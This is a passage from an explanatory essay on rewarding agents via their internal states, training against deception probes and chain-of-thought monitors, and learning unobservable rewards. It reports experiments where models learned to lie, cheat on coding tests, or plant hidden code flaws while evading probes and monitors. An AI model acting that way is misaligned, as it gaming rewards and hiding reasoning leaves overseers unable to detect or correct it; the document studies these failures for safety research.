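A reward that reads an agent's internal states could help with breaches that nobody detects. Byrnes imagines an omnipotent being offering him a button that would vaporise a planet of happy aliens and give his spouse a small bubble tea. No one else would ever know. He says he would refuse, and that pressing the button would still have consequences for him. He would know what he had done, and he hypothesises that his brain's reward function would respond to that knowledge.

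One weakness of rewarding beliefs is that a person can sometimes get the reward by thinking the right thing. Byrnes suggests that people get small doses of approval, perhaps 10,000 times a day, by imagining how they look to their friends. He says this pleasure is fainter than that of really impressing someone, but much easier to get.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk reviews the evidence. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the regions he assigns to steering. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus, one of those regions, that help control loneliness and mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, though a simple reward system might need only one. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond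 to how closely each note matches its memory of an older bird's song, but this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

The songbird result is the closest of these to what Byrnes needs, because the signal depends on both the sound and a memory inside the bird. The mouse and fly results fit his theory, but would also fit many other theories that give the brain a lot of innate machinery. None of these results shows a reward triggered by a belief about a faraway friend. The essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

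### Selecting for thoughts the detector misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the main objection to interpretability-based rewards in 2022. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on what a tool reveals about how the model produced it, because they rely on the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving. Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) and agrees that training a language model this way, using the straightforward approach, is almost certainly a very bad idea.

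The mathematics of training shows two ways the detector can lose. Let θ be the weights of a language model, *y* a text it writes, and *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) its activations while writing that text. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations; let *p* be its score for deception. If *R* is the ordinary reward and λ sets the size of the penalty, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)-\lambda\,p(h_\theta(y))\right]$$

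Training adjusts θ in the direction that increases *J* fastest, which is the gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(y)-\lambda\,p(h_\theta(y))\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\,p(h_\theta(y))\right]$$

The first term makes the model more likely to write texts that earn a high total reward. The second lowers the probe's score by changing the activations behind a text without changing the text itself. The second term can therefore teach the model to tell the same lie with a lower probe score, because the same weights produce both the lie and the activations that the probe reads.

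Ordinary RL on language models uses only the first term. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, prove this for standard policy-gradient methods, in which the probe's score only multiplies the update. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of this research, calls the result underrated but says it does not make careless training against probes safe. The first term still reinforces any lie that happens to get a low score from the probe. And because the same weights produce the model's text and its activations, changing what it writes can also change its activations.

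### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes's reply to Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz is that brains don't have this problem in its obvious form, because they store beliefs and desires in different places and update them in different ways. A person can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. He offers a deliberately oversimplified model in which a plan is a list of numbers *b* on the belief side, and its desirability is a weighted sum:

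$$V(\text{plan})=w\cdot b(\text{plan})$$

Reward changes the weights *w*, while prediction errors change the beliefs *b*. If an interpretability tool reads *b* and its output goes into the reward, the reward changes what the agent wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs the tool reads. An agent that learns to dislike deceptive plans would still represent a deceptive plan as deceptive, because the representation exists to make accurate predictions. The curiosity bonus similarly uses a predictor that the reward doesn't train.

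The post originally said that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the tool's faithfulness. On 13 February Byrnes added a correction, crediting a discussion with Rhys Gould. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. Reward won't create the second plan from nothing, but if the agent ever carries it out by chance, the reward it earns makes the agent more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might earn a partial reward, and the agent could improve it from there.

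That correction restores much of the case against behaviourist rewards. "Don't deceive unless the tool will miss it" predicts this reward better than "don't deceive", just as "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" predicts a behaviourist reward better than "follow the rules". A commenter raised this objection to Byrnes's earlier post on scheming, and Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the pessimistic argument applies perfectly well to some non-behaviourist rewards, such as curiosity. Separating beliefs from desires makes it harder for the agent to devise a plan the tool will miss, but the tool still won't catch everything.

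Byrnes doesn't claim that the human version is robust either. He thinks people learn to avoid triggering social reactions they find unpleasant while still understanding the situation. For example, he believes some autistic adults find the innate response to eye contact or to another person's anger so strong that they have directed their attention elsewhere since childhood. They still know that the other person is angry, but in his terms, that belief is only weakly connected to the reward.

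It is also unclear how to build the separation into a language model, where the same weights handle both. One commenter on the February post suggested gradient routing, which restricts each kind of training signal to chosen parts of a network. Rewards from an interpretability tool would then update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that nobody knows whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

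### Where would the labels come from?

The tool that reads the agent's internal states is usually a classifier trained on labelled examples, and the people who label them may know less than the agent does. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, described this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI predicts what will happen in the vault, so its internal state may include whether the diamond is still there. The developers train a second program, the reporter, to read that state and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter could translate what the AI knows, or it could work out what a person watching the camera would believe and answer with that.

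| What happened | Human label | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is there and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond is gone, and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No | No |
| Diamond is gone, and a picture of it covers the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters fit the labels equally well as long as the people are right. If any example like the last row gets into the training data, the translating reporter does worse, because it contradicts a mistaken label. More labels of the same quality won't help. Leaving out every case where people might be wrong would remove the penalty, but the remaining data still wouldn't distinguish the two reporters.

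The imitating reporter computes something very similar to *G*<sub>obs</sub>, the apparent value that RLHF learns in Lang and colleagues' model. A reward based on this reporter would depend on the agent's internal state but still favor looking good. Developers could prefer the simplest reporter that fits the labels, hoping that translating the AI's thoughts is simpler than imitating a person. ARC considered this and found no guarantee that it is, because translation could be more complicated if the AI thinks about the world in terms very different from ours.

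Thought assessors would have the same problem. A predictor trained on visible spiders has to generalize to hidden ones, and its training doesn't determine whether it tracks spiders or only their appearance.

### What happened with lie detectors in training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether using a lie detector in training makes a model honest. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks the company's app whether anything has gone wrong lately. The app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer is that nothing unusual happened.

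The researchers trained a detector to read activations from the middle of the network, using reliable labels for 5 per cent of the examples. They labelled the rest by simulating evaluators who valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. These evaluators preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. (The paper says they preferred a detected lie 5 per cent of the time, but its own formula gives about 12.) The researchers then trained models, mainly a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, on these preferences and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained models lied.

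With GRPO, an RL algorithm in which the model tries out its own answers, some models lied more than 85 per cent of the time and evaded the detector. GRPO produced honest models when the detector was good enough or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post on whether to use such signals in training, says the shift from evasion to honesty came as the share of lies detected rose from about 70 to 80 per cent. With DPO, which learns only from the prepared pairs of answers, the lying rate stayed below 25 per cent for realistic detectors.

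That is a much higher bar than simple arithmetic suggests. With rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for honesty and −1 for a detected lie, the threshold formula for cheating gives (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), so honesty should earn more reward on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model that can explore may find the kinds of lie the detector misses, like the agent that cheated only on the unwatched server. This would also explain why DPO did better, since a model that never tries its own answers during training can't discover which lies go undetected. That isn't very reassuring, because companies use methods that explore, and these usually produce more capable models.

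Cundy and Gleave made the incentive to lie explicit. Taufeeque and colleagues used coding tasks in which models discover on their own how to cheat, by writing code that returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Their probes were meant to detect deception in general and had not been trained on these tasks. Some models cheated in ways that the probes scored as honest. In others, training changed the activations so that the probes stopped working. When the penalties for triggering the probe and for diverging from the original model were both large enough, training produced honest models that passed as many tests as models that had never had a reason to cheat. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* reports that this held for all four models studied.

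Probes can also fail when developers don't train against them. In one of their environments, ordinary RL with no probe in the reward cut the probes' accuracy from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The trained models had also become more willing to say that this kind of cheating is acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception. A new probe trained on these tasks could still identify the cheating perfectly. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift.

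The review contrasts this with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model specifically for harmful answers that a probe missed. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30 per cent of the evasion effect remained, so training had changed the model's activations as well as its words. A plausible reason for the difference is that their model had no honest way to earn a high reward, whereas a model that writes code can usually try to solve the problem. This suggests that probes will be least reliable on tasks where honest success is hard to find, which are also the tasks where cheating is most tempting.

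In another experiment in the review, a model could tamper with the program that scored its answers to programming puzzles. A penalty based on a probe that was only about 80 per cent accurate eliminated the cheating in every run. The probe worked better than a ground-truth monitor whose accuracy had been deliberately reduced to 90 per cent. The researchers suspect that the probe detected early signs of cheating, though they also saw hints of evasion in a minority of runs.

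### Using probes to reduce false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used probes for the more practical purpose of reducing hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. They had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check and label claims made by Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) using web search. They then trained small probes on Gemma's activations to imitate those labels.

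One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model can then maintain, retract or correct each one, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies that score by ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic. During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. This removes the second term of the gradient, because the trained model can affect the frozen copy's activations, and therefore its own score, only by changing what it writes.

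The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model learning to make fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more cautious. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31 per cent without any RL. The 58 per cent figure also relies on picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

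The model showed little sign of having learned to fool the probes, which worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. The trained model also made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't avoided errors by making fewer claims. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check everything.

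Probe scores were also better than Gemma's own written ratings at picking the best of 256 attempted corrections, with a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. This is some evidence that activations can contain knowledge a model's text leaves out, although the probes learned from Gemini's labels. Gemini also graded the final results, so any consistent mistake it makes would appear in both the training and the test. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which helps for claims that a person can look up.

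Prasad and colleagues say it is plausible that further training would eventually teach the model to evade the probes. Hallucinations are also a fairly easy case, because a model can do well by stating what it knows and admitting ignorance otherwise, and it has no obvious incentive to preserve its mistakes. Success here is therefore weaker evidence about a model that gains something by deceiving. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also keeps the critic that computes its internal reward frozen during training, partly for stability, and leaves critics that adapt to the changing agent for future work.

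### Chains of thought

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this visible text to learn what a model is thinking. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought kept cheating at coding tasks without making this obvious in its reasoning. Josh Levy observed that the monitor checked the model's reasoning but not its actions. If it had checked both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both.

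An Anthropic experiment gives Levy's suggestion some support. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code while avoiding detection. They used two monitors, one that saw only the code and one that also saw the model's reasoning. Reasoning helped the model when they trained it against either monitor alone. When they trained it against both, it couldn't use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning.

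Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict when training will make a chain of thought less informative. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. They predicted that monitoring would get worse if the two parts conflicted, so that the output received more reward when the model did something its reasoning was penalised for mentioning. They expected no change if the parts were unrelated and an improvement if they were aligned. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make monitoring less effective, and these rewards were also hard to optimise. On this view, a reward for clear English in the chain of thought is probably safer than a penalty for admitting to a cheat that still increases the output reward.

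The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought. This removes the direct incentive to hide things there, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that it may not be enough. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start producing safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, since the answer follows from the reasoning, so training reinforces both. The paper describes two mitigations that help.

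Keeping graders from seeing an agent's reasoning is also difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several times Anthropic failed to do so. In the most recent case, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it.

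### Which detectors should stay out of training?

Goodfire's work provoked an argument in 2026 about whether Mowshowitz's rule should be absolute. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He saw no fundamental reason to allow rewards based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. He also argued that some things might be much easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

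Bronson Schoen replied that it is important to keep a detector that training hasn't touched. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and if they train on that, they can check the activations. But if they train on the activations and no longer see the bad behaviour, the model may just have learned to hide it, and they have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "activations" covers many different things. If training defeats one kind of probe, another kind may still work, and so may a probe for a different concept. He was more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because this might teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained their probes and found that it made little difference to honesty.

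Matt MacDermott has a calculation that shows why an untouched detector is worth so much. Suppose that only 10 per cent of a developer's ideas for training an AI produce an aligned one. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned AIs and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas one at a time and discards any AI that fails, the chance that an AI which passes is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5$$

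If the developer instead makes the test part of the training objective, and small changes to the weights are enough to fool the test, nearly every AI will pass and the chance stays at 10 per cent. But if becoming honest were an easier change than fooling the test, training on the test would do better than discarding the AIs that fail it. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* describes a similar trade-off between the benefit if the training generalises and the risk of selecting a better schemer.

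Wentworth rejects training against detectors of bad *outputs* too, since this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* grants that this position is consistent but concludes that developers should probably train on some detectors and keep others for evaluation. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* agrees, and prefers probes to chain-of-thought monitors as training signals. Developers can hold back probes trained on other data or layers, and can train new ones afterwards. But if a model moves its reasoning out of the chain of thought, no chain-of-thought monitor will find it.

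Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability tools that need little compute for training and slower, more powerful ones for testing. It concedes that simple ways of training against a probe fail, and that its most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent things, which limits how independent the two sets of tools can be. Nobody has measured that independence well. Schoen expects companies to use any technique that helps their products unless somebody proves that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily show that concealment happens, but that they would also have to show that the tools it breaks are useful for something important. He doesn't think anyone has done that yet for tools that read activations, apart from probes that detect misuse.

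## Can an agent learn to pursue something it never observes?

Alice, the donor in Dominica, never sees the children her money saves, but she can still choose sensibly between charities by reading survey teams' reports. Without such reports, she might never learn which charity to support, no matter how long she kept giving.

### Two buttons and a green light

Suppose Alice presses one of two buttons every day. One button saves a life and the other does nothing. She doesn't know which is which, and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Whichever button she presses, a green light comes on.

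| | If the left button works | If the right button works |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing left | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for pressing right | 0 | 1 |
| What Alice sees | Green light | Green light |

This is a simplified version of an example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. If Alice presses the left button with probability *q*, her expected reward that day is

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$$

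whatever *q* is. Experimenting doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict the green light with certainty, so seeing it never changes her probabilities. After a thousand days she still has even odds. Somebody who knew which button worked would press it every day and earn 1, twice what Alice can expect.

Alice knows exactly what she values, but she fails to learn because two outcomes she values differently will always look the same to her. An agent can also fail to learn because it makes a mistake it can't undo, which Kosoy calls a trap. Alice faces no traps, since she can change buttons any morning.

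### Replacing the reward with its expected value

An agent that can't see its reward could work out what the reward probably is. If *h* is the history of its actions and observations and *R(s)* is the hidden reward, it can use

$$\bar r(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s)\mid h\right]$$

in place of *R*. Kosoy shows that this preserves expected utility, meaning that every policy has the same expected total reward as before. An agent that only has to pick the policy with the highest expected utility loses nothing by the change. The belief-state version of the cleaning robot, which gained nothing by closing its eyes, relied on the same idea.

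The change does not preserve regret, a standard measure of how well an agent learns. Regret is the agent's shortfall against a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. If *U*<sub>e</sub>(π) is the utility of policy π in environment *e*, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_e\left[\max_{\pi'}U_e(\pi')-U_e(\pi)\right]$$

With the hidden reward, Alice's regret is one half per day forever. With the expected reward, pressing either button counts as one half, so the reference agent also earns one half. Alice's regret is then zero, and she would look like a perfect learner. Kosoy explains that the reference agent now behaves as if it knows how the observable part of the world works, but has to compute the reward as if it didn't.

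So expected reward is a good guide to what Alice should do today, but low regret under it isn't evidence that she is learning what she cares about. Expected reward is also a more complicated function than the original reward, and Kosoy points out that a general-purpose learning algorithm might need far more computation to handle it.

### Rewards that some experiment could reveal

Kosoy excludes rewards like Alice's buttons by assigning reward to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state μ specifies the probability of every observation after every possible sequence of actions and observations. If two hidden states give all the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. This is true of the two outcomes behind the green light, and of two worlds that differ only in whether an undetectable Flying Spaghetti Monster exists.

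An instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function *R* from instrumental states to real numbers. Affine means that, for any two states μ and ν and any *p* between 0 and 1,

$$R(p\mu+(1-p)\nu)=pR(\mu)+(1-p)R(\nu)$$

Suppose a coin toss decides between two states. No experiment can help someone who missed the toss distinguish the result from a single state with the averaged probabilities. The reward therefore has to be the average of the two states' rewards, or it would again depend on something unobservable. Continuity implies that two states have nearly equal rewards if their observable consequences are the same for long enough into the future.

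Kosoy proves that these functions correspond to experiments. An experiment is a policy π that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded rule *r* that scores the history it produces. The average score

$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}\left[r(h)\right]$$

is always an instrumental reward function. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, some experiment has exactly that average score. It gives the agent an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state that existed when the experiment began.

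For example, suppose Alice values a healthy child at 1 and a child with malaria at 0. She can pay for a test that comes back clear for 90 per cent of healthy children and 20 per cent of infected ones. She scores a clear result as 8/7 and a positive result as −2/7. The average score for a healthy child is 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1, and for an infected child it is 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0. Alice can't be certain from one test whether a child is healthy, and neither score is a possible value of the reward, but over many children the average score approaches the average reward.

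An experiment can also destroy the thing it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, a hypothetical AI that values paperclips, working levers on the outside of a box. The levers control manipulators that can bend the scrap metal inside into paperclips. Mice also run around in the box and wreak havoc. Clippy hears noises that give it a rough idea of what is happening. It can open a shutter to look inside, but the levers don't work while the shutter is open, and opening it makes the manipulators thrash and ruin the shape of the metal.

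Clippy should therefore look occasionally, to learn which lever movements produce paperclips, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. Most of its paperclips will exist only while it can't see them. An agent that valued the *sight* of paperclips would need them to be there only when it looked.

### How quickly can the agent learn?

Kosoy also proves a regret bound, a limit on how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment at the start. In her setting, the agent sees the full state but doesn't know how the reward depends on it. Her example is a robot that has to sort balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but it has to experiment to find out which metal is heavier.

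The algorithm picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It then runs a reward experiment, updates those beliefs and starts again. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward experiment with bounded expected length in every environment, and no traps.

Let γ be the discount factor, so the agent cares about roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most about

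$$C\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t)(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here *t* is the longest expected length of an experiment, and τ is the largest possible difference in value between two starting states. *D*₁ and *D*₂ measure how complicated the set of possible reward functions is, and *C* is a constant.

The bound falls to zero as the agent's horizon grows, whereas Alice's regret stays at a half. But learning is slower than with a visible reward, because the agent has to stop earning reward to measure it. The corresponding bound for a visible reward has a square root. Ignoring the constants and the logarithm, an agent with a horizon of a million steps would have a bound of 0.01 per step, compared with 0.001 if the reward were visible. In the proof, the time between experiments grows with the cube root of the horizon, so this agent would run an experiment about every hundred steps.

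Kosoy cautions that the formula leaves out a term that becomes negligible in the limit but might be significant in practice. The term depends on the number of states, which could be enormous in a realistic environment.

### When the agent does not survive

The assumption that there are no traps excludes any agent that can die. But an agent might care about what happens after it is destroyed. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot whose client is under fire. If the only way to stop the bullets is with its body, blocking them may be the robot's best action, even though it will never observe whether the client escaped.

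Her formalism assumes that the agent acts and observes forever. A simple way to add death is to give the agent the same blank observation at every step after it dies. But then all deaths have the same observable consequences, so they form a single instrumental state with a single reward. Suppose the robot gets 1 per step while its client is alive, 0 per step after the client dies, and 0.5 per step once the robot itself is dead. It would step in front of a bullet that was about to kill the client, even if the bullet would pass through it and kill the client anyway. If the client died of old age, the robot would do better by destroying itself.

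Kosoy considers treating the dead agent as a ghost, which still observes the world but can't affect it. An AI that watches a room through a camera might find this hypothesis natural, because predicting that the video will continue is simpler than predicting that it will stop. She thinks the idea is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. Alternatively, the designer could allow many dead states that look alike but have different rewards. The robot could then weigh its client's chances in the ordinary way, but it would have no guarantee of learning the right answer, because these rewards are as unobservable as those of Alice's buttons.

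Kosoy also suggests combining her reward functions with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an external advisor who knows where the traps are. The robot would learn about most rewards by experiment and rely on the advisor for the value of worlds in which it no longer exists. She thought it plausible that this agent could be guaranteed to learn, but left the proof for later. The agent would also help shut itself down if the advisor would choose that. Kosoy speculates that people who die for others may be following similar advice from their society. On this model, individual sacrifice makes sense, but humanity as a whole would have no outside advisor to tell it to sacrifice itself.

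### Paying to see the reward

In other problems, an agent can see its exact reward only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out and the sensors are off, it receives no penalty. But the spill is still bad, and the robot shouldn't conclude from the lack of feedback that it can do as it likes.

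In their model, a second process called the monitor controls what the agent sees. The environment produces a reward *R*<sup>e</sup> at every step, but the agent may see only the symbol ⊥, which means that the monitor has hidden the reward. The agent can act on the monitor, for instance by switching on a sensor or asking the owner for feedback. These actions have a reward of their own, *R*<sup>m</sup>, which is often a cost. The agent's goal is to maximise

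$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(R^{\mathrm e}_{t+1}+R^{\mathrm m}_{t+1}\right)\right]$$

and this sum includes the rewards it doesn't see. An agent trained on the unwatched server could cheat without losing any reward. In this model it loses reward whether or not anyone is watching, so breaking a sensor wouldn't spare it the penalty. That is only a definition of the goal, though, and the agent still has to learn the hidden values somehow.

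In a small example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent on a grid can push a button to turn monitoring on, and it receives a penalty while monitoring is on. The best policy is to leave the button alone and walk to the rightmost cell, where the agent earns a positive reward that it doesn't see. But the agent can only learn this by first pushing the button.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call a problem unsolvable if there is even one reward that the agent can never observe. In their illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. They recommend a minimax policy, the best policy assuming that every permanently hidden reward is as low as possible. The agent therefore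 takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

In a larger test environment, Kazemipour and colleagues value the gold at 0.1, the treasure at 1 and the snake at −10. With those values, an agent that maximised expected utility would go left if the probability of treasure were above about 92 per cent. The minimax agent won't go left even at 99 per cent, but it doesn't need to be given a probability.

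Too much pessimism can keep an agent from finding rewards that are hard to observe, while an optimistic agent will keep returning to places where it can never observe the reward. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm alternates between episodes in which the agent earns as much as it can under pessimistic assumptions and episodes in which it tries to observe rewards it hasn't yet seen. The second kind becomes rarer over time. They prove that the number of steps on which the agent performs noticeably worse than the minimax policy has an upper bound proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of observing any reward that the agent can observe at all.

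In one test, some cells had a permanently hidden reward of −10, and the monitor, when on, showed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The algorithm learned to avoid the hidden cells, while the best earlier method kept visiting them. The algorithm also did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five. But the hidden cells in the first test really did have the worst possible reward, so pessimism about them was bound to help. That test doesn't measure how much the agent would lose if hidden rewards were usually good.

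*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless", which is worse than unsolvable, if any policy could be optimal, for example because the agent never sees any reward. Alice's button problem is hopeless if she allows for any possible payoff. Pessimism doesn't help her, because she would assign both buttons the same low value.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm also treats every combination of state and action separately, so a penalty for spilling water in the kitchen doesn't help the robot judge a spill in the hall. In a later version of the same paper on generalisation, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study agents that can apply what they learn in one situation to another. This would let the robot guess that a spill in the hall is bad too, but it can't check the guess if it never gets feedback there.

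### Goals stated in an outdated model

A learning agent may also discover that its goal refers to things that don't exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model, which may not mention them at all, so the agent can no longer work out how good a situation is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment.

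An agent that valued only its own inputs wouldn't have this problem, because those inputs keep the same form whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

De Blanc instead looks for a translation φ from the new model to the old one. It maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the agent values the new state at the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. To test this, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. This prediction should be close to the new model's direct one, and the two models should also predict similar observations. His program searches for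 φ and a reverse translation that together minimize the total error.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
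|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But this is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is there. If its goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same translation would assign a value of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle cell, and it is hard to say whether that is right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

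Kosoy's instrumental reward functions avoid the crisis because they depend only on actions and observations, which both models share. They still differ from valuing the agent's own inputs, because the reward depends on what an experiment *would* show, even if the agent never runs it. But a designer who starts with a goal about atoms has to turn it into such a function, and the original model covers only some of the possible instrumental states. Kosoy suggests choosing the simplest extension to the rest. She doesn't know whether de Blanc's translation would produce a valid instrumental reward function, and sees no reason why it should.

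### The agent's own experience

The quality of any subjective experiences an AI system has may be even harder to observe. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) asks what would follow if AI systems had qualia, subjective experiences such as pain and pleasure, and designers counted the quality of those experiences alongside performance. He calls the question speculative and assumes both points without arguing for them.

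Thomas's model separates the state of the environment from the agent's memory, which includes everything about the agent that affects what happens next, such as its learned weights. An objective that counted the agent's experience would presumably depend on this memory and so be non-behaviourist.

To connect memory with experience, he draws on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system, whether the system is a brain or a computer. One candidate is temporal-difference error, a quantity that many RL algorithms use for learning:

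$$\delta_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t)$$

*V* is the agent's estimate of future reward, so the error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. Some neuroscience research suggests that dopamine plays a similar role in parts of the human brain. If RL agents have experiences, and similar mental states produce similar experiences, a positive error might feel to an agent something like a rise in dopamine feels to a person.

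Adding up these errors would be a poor measure of an agent's welfare, though. Once the agent predicted its reward accurately, the errors would average zero however much reward it received. An agent that consistently underestimated its future reward would score higher.

An engineer could record the agent's entire memory and still not know whether it felt anything. Suppose the hypothesis that positive errors are pleasant and the hypothesis that the agent feels nothing predict the same behaviour and activations. No experiment on the system could then distinguish them, so no instrumental reward function could assign them different values. Functionalism doesn't settle the question, because it defines mental states by their roles and leaves open whether any experience accompanies them. Thomas therefore has to assume the link between mental states and experience separately, and he expects that dualists,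 who think a mind needs something non-physical, would probably deny that AI systems have what a mind requires.

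## Does valuing the world instead of the reward signal prevent wireheading?

An obvious way to prevent wireheading is to give an agent goals about the world instead of goals about its own inputs. For example, a photograph of paperclips would satisfy an agent that values the sight of paperclips, but not one that values paperclips themselves. This approach works well in theory when the designers can write the goal down, but much less well when the agent has to learn its goal from reward.

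### The delusion box

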